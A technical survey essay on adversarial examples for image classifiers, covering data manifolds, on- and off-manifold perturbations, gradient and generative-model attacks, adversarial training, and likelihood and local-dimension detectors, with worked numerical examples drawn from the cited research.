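# On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples and their relation to generalization error

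## Data manifolds and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice or care about, but that the model then gets wrong, even though it does very well on ordinary images. One family of explanations is geometric. Real images fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images, called the data manifold. Since a model's training images all come from the manifold, there is no particular reason to expect the model to behave well elsewhere. If the small changes push an image off the manifold, adversarial examples are different from ordinary mistakes, but if the changed image stays on it, they may be the same mistakes, found by deliberate search. The distinction matters in practice because it determines whether making a classifier more accurate also makes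 it harder to fool.

### Classifiers, errors and attacks

An image with D pixel values is a point in a D-dimensional space, where D is called the ambient dimension. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 values, and a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072. A classifier assigns a label to every point in the image space, including the vast majority that look like random noise. Its decision boundaries are the surfaces where the label changes.

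Suppose that images and their true labels are drawn at random from a fixed data distribution. The generalization error is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new image from this distribution. Nobody can compute it because the distribution is unknown, so researchers estimate it with the test error, the fraction of images kept out of training that the classifier mislabels. Both errors are averages over images from the distribution, so they give no information about points that the distribution never produces.

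A perturbation δ is a list of D numbers added to an image x. Researchers keep it small by limiting its norm. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, define the two norms used here. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, adding 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Adding 0.1 to only one corner pixel gives the same L∞ norm, but an L2 norm of 0.1. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use this example to show that the L∞ norm does not measure how noticeable a change is to a person. The limit on the norm, ε, is a rough substitute for the condition that a person would still give the image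 the same label.

Attackers find harmful perturbations by search. Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the true label y a low probability. An attack leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to raise the same loss. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It repeats one step:

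$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) ran the attack for up to 40 steps from each of five random starting points, with ε = 0.3. The procedure does not use a manifold, and they call its result a regular adversarial example.

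Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can try every perturbation, so published figures come from the strongest attacks tried and are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient search gets close to the worst perturbation, though they concede that an isolated point with much higher loss could still exist.

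The same search yields a defence, adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images, which must be regenerated as θ changes. With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

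### Manifolds, and directions on and off them

A manifold of intrinsic dimension k is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space up close. A curve has k = 1 and a surface has k = 2. Stutz and colleagues built an image collection with a known manifold, using a program that takes a letter in some font and shifts, shears, scales and rotates it. Varying these few settings produces a low-dimensional manifold inside a 784-dimensional space. The possible settings make up the latent space, and the program that turns them into images is the decoder. For photographs, only learned approximations of such a program are available, and researchers disagree about what should count as the manifold.

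At any point, the manifold has k independent tangent directions, which run along it, and D − k normal directions, which are perpendicular to it. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) give each class its own manifold, define the data manifold as the union of these, and base their argument mainly on the codimension, D − k. Published estimates of k put the codimension for MNIST at over 700. They also point out that a classifier robust to every perturbation up to ε must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and that this tube has D dimensions although the manifold has only k.

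The projection of a point onto the manifold is the nearest point on it, and the distance between the two measures how far off the manifold the original point is. The projection is well defined only if the nearest point is unique, which is not the case for the centre of a circle, for example. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard theorem that any smooth manifold of finite extent is surrounded by a tube of some positive radius, inside which every point has exactly one projection and the line to it is normal to the manifold. The theorem does not establish how wide that tube is for real images compared with the ε of a typical attack.

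Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, explain the main idea with data on line segments in a plane. In a version with numbers, red points fill the horizontal axis from −3 to −1, and blue points fill it from 1 to 3. Here D = 2, k = 1, and the codimension is 1. Left and right are tangent directions, and up and down are normal. A person would label any point in the plane by which side of the vertical axis it is on. But a classifier can label every data point correctly without learning this rule, because any boundary that passes through the gap without touching either segment separates the two classes. Suppose the learned boundary rises through the gap, then bends right and runs 0.1 above the blue segment, while its other end bends left and runs 0.1 below the red one. The classifier labels points above the curve red and points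 below it blue.

The classifier's generalization error is zero. But if the blue point (2, 0) moves up by 0.15, the classifier labels it red, although a person would still label it blue. Along the axis, the same point would have to move 2 units, into the gap, before its label changed. The data determine the classifier's output along the segments, and away from them it extrapolates. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that the picture most people have in mind, with clusters of data filling a square and a curve between them, hides this because it leaves no empty space beside the data.

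Suppose the classifier also answers red on the part of the blue segment from 1.90 to 1.95. If the data are spread evenly, its generalization error rises to 1.25%. It still classifies (2, 0) correctly, but a perturbation of 0.07 to the left gives (1.93, 0), where it answers red although the true label is still blue. This is an on-manifold adversarial example. Stutz and colleagues require that the original class still be the most probable one at the perturbed point under the data distribution. If a perturbation changed the true label from blue to red and the classifier also answered red, the classifier would be correct. A large enough test set would eventually include points like (1.93, 0), but it would never include (2, 0.15) because that point is off the manifold.

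Any perturbation δ is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part, and most perturbations have both. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of δ. The push (−0.07, 0.15) has tangent part −0.07 and normal part 0.15. For images, the normal part is usually much larger, even when the perturbation is not adversarial. A random perturbation has on average a fraction k/D of its squared length in tangent directions, which is 2.6% if, for example, k = 20 and D = 784. Random noise therefore also leaves the manifold, almost at a right angle. Saying that adversarial perturbations leave the manifold is not very informative without also saying how far they go and why those particular directions do harm.

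Curvature complicates the split between on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations. On a curved manifold, a step in a tangent direction leaves the surface slightly. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a tangent step of 0.1 ends 0.005 outside the circle. Staying on the manifold therefore requires following the curve, for instance by moving in the latent space and decoding the result.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a classifier can withstand tangent perturbations everywhere and small normal perturbations at nearly every point, yet have no robustness to small perturbations that combine the two directions. In their contrived example, the data fill an interval of length 1 and all have the same label, so moving along the interval does no harm. The decision boundary lies far above the interval except at many narrow, evenly spaced dips. With 100 dips, each 0.0001 wide and reaching down to a height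 of 0.05, only 1% of the data lie directly below a dip. But every point is within about 0.01 of a dip along the interval, so a diagonal perturbation of less than 0.1 can fool the classifier everywhere.

### Where the question came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's answer, and for every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. One of their small MNIST networks had a test error of 1.64%, but perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) made it misclassify all its training images. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on those images. This is hard to reconcile with good generalization. They suggested that the errors lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, which a test set almost never hits but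 which are close to nearly every image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin later constructed a rule like this, which sorts positive from negative numbers correctly except at the rationals, and asked by what mechanism a network would learn anything so strange.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are close to linear. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε times the number of pixels times the average absolute weight. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the sum grows by 196 times the average absolute weight, though no pixel moves by more than 0.25. On MNIST, a single step along the sign of the gradient with ε =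 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4%. Goodfellow et al. also found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers along one such direction, which is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets.

Tanay and Griffin objected to the linear account because the model's output on the unperturbed image grows with the number of pixels, as does the change caused by the perturbation, so the ratio between them stays constant. When they enlarged MNIST digits to 200 × 200, with over 50 times as many pixels, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked the same size as before. They also built two classes of images, each image half noise and half solid black or white, on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. They proposed instead that adversarial examples arise because a boundary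 can separate the classes well on the data but extend beyond the data at a tilt that keeps it close to them.

The idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold was not entirely new, since Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked that correct answers occur only on a "thin manifold" around the data. In 2018 Stutz and colleagues described this view as widely accepted but noted that it had little experimental support. The same year, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reported errors on the manifold itself, in an artificial problem where its shape is known exactly. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reported no evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, although Stutz and colleagues had by then measured their distances from the manifold on a dataset of synthetic letters. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*,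 thought the hypothesis had received remarkably little attention. They also give the best reason for framing it in terms of a manifold. They point out that adversarial examples clearly do not come from the same distribution as test images, but that it is awkward to call a single image "out of distribution", whereas one can ask whether a single image lies on a surface.

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) still uses this distinction to divide a classifier's expected loss under attack into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, but it defines the manifolds in the network's internal features rather than in pixel space. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead studies the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, typically above 90%.

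This example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an attack that can change any pixel ends up off the manifold, at a point like (2, 0.15), or on it, at a point like (1.93, 0). The second is whether errors on the manifold are just test errors. On the two segments they are, since each is a data point that the classifier gets wrong. But only 1.25% of the data fall in the misclassified stretch, while another 5% are correctly classified and lie within 0.1 of it. Vulnerability on the manifold is therefore larger than the test error even when the manifold is a line, and the example doesn't show how large the gap can become in many dimensions.

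## Measuring whether a perturbation leaves the manifold

Stutz and colleagues measured the distance from perturbed images to the manifold in two ways, one for synthetic letters, where they knew the manifold, and one for handwritten digits, where they had to approximate it.

### Distance to the nearest image

The synthetic letters, a dataset called FONTS, are A to J in 1,000 fonts, and six numbers set the shift, shear, scale and rotation of each image. Given an adversarial example x̃, the task is to find the settings z whose decoded image is closest to it:

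$$\tilde z = \arg\min_z \|\tilde x - \mathrm{dec}(z)\|_2^2$$

Gradient descent solves this much as it solves the attack problem. At each step, the search decodes the current six settings, compares the result with x̃ pixel by pixel, and adjusts the settings to reduce the difference. Stutz and colleagues allowed only settings the program could have used, and kept the original image's letter and font fixed. They report in their *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that they ran 100 steps and that more did not help.

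The original image x is on the manifold, so the distance from an adversarial example to the manifold is at most the length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖. For 4,377 regular adversarial examples, the measured distance was almost exactly ‖δ‖. The search for the closest image on the manifold nearly always led back to the original image, and Stutz and colleagues concluded that the perturbations leave the manifold almost at a right angle. Their distances are upper bounds, because a search with the font held fixed cannot find a closer image in a similar font.

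For EMNIST, an enlarged version of MNIST, there is no program that generates the images. Stutz and colleagues instead took the 50 nearest neighbours of the perturbed image and subtracted the original image from each. This gives 50 directions, which form the columns of a matrix X. They then looked for the combination of these directions that comes closest to the perturbation:

$$\beta^* = \arg\min_\beta \|X\beta - \delta\|_2^2$$

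Xβ* is the part of the perturbation that the neighbours can account for, and the length of the remainder is the estimated distance to the manifold. If a corner pixel is black in the original and all 50 neighbours, any brightening of that pixel goes into the remainder. Here too, the remainder was nearly as long as the perturbation. Adversarial examples that Stutz and colleagues had built with a generative model to stay near the manifold gave clearly smaller distances, so the estimate does reflect closeness to the manifold. It is still crude, because fifty neighbours can miss directions in which digits really vary, which makes the distance too large, or span directions that leave a curved manifold, which makes it too small. The method also requires the original image, so it can't be used to detect adversarial examples.

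### What a random direction would give

Whether these distances are surprising depends on what random noise would give, which is calculated here rather than measured. For FONTS, with k = 6 and D = 784, the expected tangent share of the noise's squared length is k/D, or 0.77%. The normal part then has a length of √(1 − 6/784), or 99.6% of the noise's length, and the noise is about 5° from perpendicular to the manifold. For the span of 50 neighbours on EMNIST, the same calculation gives a normal part with 96.8% of the noise's length.

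The measurements by Stutz and colleagues establish their claim that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold. But a perturbation being nearly orthogonal to the manifold is not by itself evidence that the classifier is especially weak off the manifold, since random noise would give almost the same distances. On FONTS, it would be more informative to compare the small tangent part of the perturbation with the 8.7% of its length expected by chance.

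Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a right angle. Suppose that after successful training the expected loss g is constant on the manifold near x. Then g(x′) − g(x) = 0 for any nearby point x′ on the manifold, and by the mean value theorem the gradient of g at some point between x and x′ is perpendicular to x′ − x. As x′ approaches x, the direction of x′ − x becomes tangent to the manifold. The gradient at x must therefore be perpendicular to all tangent directions, so an attack that follows the gradient starts off at a right angle to the manifold.

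The derivation is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. If the loss is constant on the manifold around x, there are no on-manifold adversarial examples near x. If the loss is only close to constant, the gradient's direction depends on how the loss's slope along the manifold compares with its slope away from the manifold. Both may be small, so they have to be measured experimentally.

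### Sensitivity along and away from the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angles between adversarial perturbations and the normal directions on a synthetic dataset of two concentric circles, placed in spaces of different dimension. In codimension 500, nearly all perturbations were within 20° of the normal directions, but nearly all random directions would be too. Codimension 1 is more informative because a random direction in the plane has only an 11% chance of being within 10° of the normal, and 88% of the perturbations were that close. However, a perfect classifier would produce the same result, because the normal to one circle points straight at the other circle, where the true label is different.

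Shamir and colleagues compared attacks along the manifold with attacks perpendicular to it on real images. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and decodes them back into an image. Changing each number slightly in turn and decoding the result gives k directions, which they used as the tangent space. They then ran three L2 attacks on each image: one unrestricted, one with every step projected onto the tangent space, and one with every step projected onto the normal directions.

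Attacks in the normal directions needed perturbations only 1–3% longer than unrestricted attacks, while attacks in the tangent directions needed perturbations 3.6 to 6.2 times as long. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the average lengths were 0.305 for normal attacks and 1.87 for tangent attacks. Most of this difference follows from the number of directions available to each attack, so it is weaker evidence of a special weakness off the manifold than it appears. If the classifier is roughly linear near the image, the distance to the boundary is inversely proportional to the length of the gradient or, for an attack confined to the tangent space, to the length of the gradient's tangent part. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the confined attack would have to go about √(D/k) times as far as an unrestricted one, where D is the dimension of the input space and k is the dimension of the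 tangent space.

| Dataset | k | D | √(D/k), expected by chance | Length of perturbation ÷ length of its tangent part | Tangent attack distance ÷ unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Shamir and colleagues used √(D/k) as the baseline for the angles of unrestricted perturbations, and noted that only a ratio above it indicates a preference for off-manifold directions. Only the CIFAR-10 network's ratio exceeded the baseline. The MNIST network's perturbations were much closer to the manifold than chance predicts, which they thought might be because a linear classifier can already separate MNIST well. The attack distances follow the same pattern. The last column can be used to calculate each network's sensitivity to an average tangent direction relative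 to an average normal one. Under the linear assumption, the network was about twice as sensitive to the tangent direction on MNIST, 14% more sensitive on ImageNet, and about 20% less sensitive on CIFAR-10.

They also applied the tangent part of each perturbation alone and found that it produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the full perturbation's effect on the classifier's outputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These figures add little to the table, because for a linear classifier and a perturbation along its gradient, the tangent part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length, which is 7%, 3% and 3% in the table.

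The networks are still vulnerable off the manifold. An ideal classifier would ignore small normal perturbations, since they don't change what a person sees. These networks seem to be about as sensitive to a typical normal direction, in which the data do not vary, as to a typical direction in which they do, and there are far more normal directions. An attacker can add up tiny effects over thousands of them, so most of the total weakness is off the manifold even if no single normal direction is unusual.

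I would not put much weight on the exact ratios, however, because the approximation of the manifold is poor.

The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted perturbations had average lengths of about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. On ImageNet, the tangent space is therefore taken at a point about 260 times further from the image than the adversarial example is. Attacking on-manifold and off-manifold directions separately also misses perturbations that need both at once, like those in Zhang and colleagues' construction with narrow dips.

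Comparing equal numbers of directions would remove the counting problem. The attack in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) is suitable because it confines projected gradient descent to the directions in which images of a class vary most, or to those in which they vary least, under the same norm limit. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) examines principal components individually. These are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial perturbations generally did not follow the high-variance components, which fits the off-manifold account if those components approximate the manifold. But the components that contributed most individually were in the middle of the ranking, so networks do not simply become more vulnerable in a direction as the data vary less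 along it.

### Likelihood and local dimension

Another approach is to estimate how probable the perturbed image is. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. A PixelCNN is a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and multiplying the predicted probabilities of all the pixels gives the likelihood of the whole image. To judge whether a new image was unusual, they counted the number T of the N training images whose likelihood was no higher than that of the new image. The p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), and a value near zero means that almost every training image is more probable than the new one.

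The p-values of ordinary test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Adversarial images, with changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, had systematically lower likelihoods, often by several orders of magnitude. But images with random noise of the same maximum size also had low likelihoods, although the noise only reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 87%, while an iterated gradient attack reduced it to 0%. Random noise was even easier to detect from the p-values than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification and also reduced accuracy to 0%. Low likelihood evidently reflects the size of a perturbation more than its effect on accuracy. Song and colleagues acknowledged that noisy images leave the training distribution too, and attributed the difference in harm to a bias that many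 neural networks share. As a defence, they also used the model to move images back towards the training distribution.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point gives four times as many neighbours, and in a three-dimensional solid, eight times as many. The growth rate thus gives a local dimension, which they estimated from the distances r₁ to rₘ to the m nearest neighbours:

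$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_m(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

For example, a point on a line with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an estimated local dimension of 1.7. If the point moves 3 units off the line, the distances become more alike, at 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5, and the estimate rises to 4.2. A point off the manifold should therefore appear to have a higher local dimension than the data.

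Their detector computes this estimate at every layer of the classifier, using the layer's outputs in place of pixels and looking for neighbours in a batch of 100 normal images. A simple classifier then separates adversarial images from both normal images and images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations. This is a better control than PixelDefend had. At the network's final layer, the estimates for noisy images were similar to those for normal images, while the estimates for adversarial images differed clearly. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random harmless one, was 98.9% against an optimization-based attack and 82.4% against a one-step gradient attack.

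But on CIFAR-10, local dimension separated adversarial images from the others only in the last few layers, not in pixel space or the convolutional layers. The result is therefore evidence about the network's internal representations, and it does not show that the images left the data manifold in pixel space. In *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018) instead read the high values as a sign that the manifold folds there and brings different classes close together. The estimate alone can't show which interpretation is right, since Ma and colleagues also expected an adversarial image's neighbours to come from more than one class manifold.

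The method soon proved unreliable as a detector. Ma and colleagues had tried an attack that also minimized local dimension, and it failed at least 95.7% of the time. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, evaded the detector with attacks that ignored it and only required the classifier to be more confident in its wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 89% at the lowest confidence setting to 40% at the highest, even though they had trained the detector on the same attack at the same setting. Training the detector on a mixture of settings gave detection rates of at most about 45%. On MNIST, they also made high-confidence examples using a different network. In one set of these examples, the target network classified fewer than 2% correctly, and its detector caught only about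 31%.

Researchers now expect this kind of failure. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that attacks designed with a detector in mind often bypass seemingly reliable detectors, and includes such attacks in its evaluation. There is also a theoretical obstacle. *Learning to Verify* (2026) cites a result by Florian Tramèr that a robust detector would in principle give a classifier robust to perturbations half as large, and robust classifiers are hard to build. Suppose that a system accepts every clean image and, for any image within ε of a clean one, either rejects it or labels it correctly. To classify an image perturbed by up to ε/2, one can search within ε/2 of it for any image that the system accepts, and use that image's label. The clean image is within range, so an accepted image always exists, and any accepted image in that range is within ε of the clean one, so its label is correct. The search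 may, however, take impossibly long.

Most recent detectors don't model the manifold explicitly. *FeatureLens* (2025) reduces each image to 51 simple statistics of its frequencies, gradients, edges and textures, and gives them to a small classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the responses of models trained on images and text together. Its detector, trained only on projected gradient descent attacks, also performs well on four other families of attack, and the evaluation includes geometric baselines and attacks adapted to the detector. These results show that current attacks leave detectable traces, but the detectors don't measure an image's distance from the data manifold.

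## Building adversarial examples on the manifold with generative models

Attacks that can change any pixel almost always produce images off the manifold, so finding errors on it requires a more restricted search. The usual method changes the short code from which a generative model produces an image, rather than the image itself. Its success depends on how good the generative model is and whether the new image still shows the same thing as the original.

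### The attack in latent space

Besides a decoder, the attack needs an encoder, which turns an image x into a code z. Stutz and colleagues search for the change ζ to the code that most increases the loss of the classifier f:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta,\qquad z=\mathrm{enc}(x)$$

The limit η is the furthest that any number in the code can move. The search has five steps:

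1. Encode the image as z, and choose a random starting change ζ within the limit.
2. Decode z + ζ and classify the resulting image. If the label is wrong, stop.
3. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and then through the decoder, to find how the loss depends on each number in the code.
4. Move ζ a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Bring any number that has moved by more than η back to the limit, and return to step 2.

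The third step is where this attack differs most from one on pixels. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each pixel for a small change in each number of the code. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\zeta L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x L$$

The columns of J are tangent to the surface that the decoder produces, so multiplying the pixel gradient by the transpose of J discards the part perpendicular to the surface. The decoder maps every code to a point on the surface, so the example stays on the surface even if the surface curves and the code moves far.

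On FONTS, the code is the six settings used to make each image, and the decoder is the program that made the images. On the other datasets, Stutz and colleagues used learned models with a code of ten numbers. They set η to 0.3 and used as many steps and starting points as in their pixel attack. With the learned models, they also kept every number in the code between −2 and 2, because more extreme values were rare in training. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than regular ones. On FONTS, they were visibly rotated, sheared or shifted letters, while the learned models mostly changed the boldness or small details of a character.

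### Keeping the true label

The attack raises the loss for the original label y, which is only useful if y is still the right answer. In Definition 1 of Stutz and colleagues, a perturbed version x̃ of an image x is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

Here p(y | x̃) is the probability that x̃ has the label y under the true data distribution. If an attack turns a 5 into a 6 and the classifier predicts 6, only the first condition holds.

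Stutz and colleagues used the definition to dispute an argument by Dimitris Tsipras and others that, on some data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a simplified version of that data, each input has two numbers. The first is the label, +1 or −1, but with the wrong sign 10% of the time. The second is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +3 for the positive class and −3 for the negative class. An attacker who can change the second number by 6 can turn the positive input (−1, 3) into (−1, −3). There, the odds in favour of the negative class are 9e¹⁸, or about 590 million to one. The attacker has changed the true label, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct. Stutz and colleagues concede that other definitions of an adversarial example could lead to a different conclusion.

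The definition applies only on the manifold. Off the manifold, images have probability zero and p(y | x̃) is undefined, so the definition can't determine the true label of a regular adversarial example. Even on the manifold, nobody knows p for real images, so every practical construction has to enforce the second condition indirectly.

Stutz and colleagues train a separate generative model, a VAE-GAN, for each class. It combines the encoder and decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) with the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The encoder and decoder are trained to reproduce images while keeping the latent codes close to a standard normal distribution. The discriminator is trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones, and the decoder is also trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, which makes them sharper. A decoder trained only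 on 8s should produce an 8 from any reasonable code, so moving through its latent space should not change the digit.

A single model for all digits doesn't give this protection, because 3s and 8s share one latent space with no marked border between them. When Stutz and colleagues tried this, they reduced η to 0.1, but some of the images still changed class.

Separate class models do not fully solve the problem either. A decoder for 8s guarantees at best that x̃ could occur among 8s, whereas Definition 1 requires that x̃ be more likely to be an 8 than anything else. The two conditions differ wherever classes overlap. Kindermans and Staats object that classes overlap even on MNIST, where a 1 and a 7 can be indistinguishable. They add that with separate class models, the latent space does not include the true boundary between classes, so one cannot measure how close an image is to it.

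### Searching with a GAN

An ordinary GAN has a generator that turns codes into images but no encoder. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, therefore trained a second network, the inverter, to recover a code from an image. They then looked for the nearest code whose image gets a different label:

$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x)$$

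Here G is the generator and I is the inverter. The basic search draws 5,000 random codes close to I(x) and uses G to turn each into an image. If no image changes the classifier's answer, the search widens the range by 0.01 and draws again. Otherwise, it keeps the code closest to I(x) whose image changes the answer. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, which take a vote among decision trees.

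The generator is meant to keep the images near the manifold, but the method relies only on small changes to the latent code to preserve the label. Zhao and colleagues call this an "implicit assumption" and say that it sometimes fails. It is more likely to fail with better classifiers, because the search has to go further to fool them. On MNIST, the average distance in latent space was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy. In a pilot study with 20 digits, people said that the images looked handwritten 88% of the time when they had fooled the random forest and 71% of the time when they had fooled LeNet.

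Their photographs of churches and towers show that the search can change an image so that its original label no longer applies. To make a classifier label a church as a tower, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. In the last case, "tower" is arguably correct.

*Unrestricted adversarial examples* have no limit on how far the pixels can change, and some have no original image at all. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) makes them with a conditional GAN, whose generator takes the desired class as an input along with the code. If such a generator were perfect, its outputs would be exactly the legitimate images, and one could in principle list every error of a classifier by trying all codes and classes. *AT-GAN* (2019) writes out the objective that the 2018 method's search over codes minimizes. Its three terms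 penalize any number in the code that moves more than ε from its random starting value, favour images that a second classifier assigns to the intended class, and favour images that the target classifier gets wrong.

The label is therefore more reliable than in the method of Zhao and colleagues, because both the class input and the second classifier support it. But the second classifier also makes mistakes, and a search for images on which the two classifiers disagree will find errors by both. *AT-GAN* also notes that an image can be unrealistic even if the second classifier assigns it the intended class, so people still have to check the results. A variant of the attack adds small optimized noise to the generated image. The noise lets the attack reach images that the generator can't produce, but it also removes the only constraint that kept the result on the manifold.

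### Known transformations and exact generators

No learned model is necessary if the attacker already knows some changes that preserve the label. The transformation attack of Stutz and colleagues applies shifts, shears, scaling and rotation directly to a real image, and searches for the worst combination:

$$\max_{t\in\mathbb{R}^6}\; L\big(f(T(x;t)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|t\|_\infty\le\eta$$

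T(x; t) is the image transformed with the six settings in t. On FONTS, this is the same as the latent-space attack, because the same transformations generated the data. For handwritten digits, the attack relies on assumptions instead of a generative model. It assumes that people write digits at these angles and sizes, and that the limit is tight enough to preserve the label. A half turn, for example, makes a 6 into a 9. The attack also covers only six directions, so it can't find errors that depend on stroke thickness or loop shape.

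Kindermans and Staats avoided both assumptions by building a dataset, Squiggles, in which a program can compute the true label of any image. Each image is a 60 × 60 pixel drawing of a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code determines 100 points along the curve. One program draws the image from these points, and another checks whether the line through them crosses itself. Since the drawing program is differentiable, the latent-space attack works as before. The second program recomputes the true label after each attack, so the second condition in Definition 1 can be checked directly.

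They attacked a network that they had trained on 66 million of these images, using nine limits on the L2 norm of the change to the code, from 0.01875 to 4.8. Its accuracy was 98.75% without an attack. It was lowest, at 94.8%, with a limit of 0.075, and rose again with larger limits. Kindermans and Staats found that larger changes altered the true label more often and could also produce curves that were easier to classify.

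True robust accuracy can't rise with the limit, because a larger limit still allows every smaller change. So the 94.8% is also an upper bound on robust accuracy for every limit above 0.075, and the attack must have missed errors at the larger limits. The attack keeps raising the loss for the original label even after the curve has crossed the true boundary, where a correct classifier should have a high loss for that label. Without recomputed labels, the experiment would have counted many correct answers as successful attacks.

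### Diffusion models

Many recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Some of these attacks alter the latent representation of an existing image. As *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) explains, DiffAttack runs the generation process backwards from the image to a latent representation, changes that representation, and generates the image again. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses a simpler method, changing only the latent representation from a pretrained diffusion model's VAE and relying on the decoder to keep the changes smooth and coherent.

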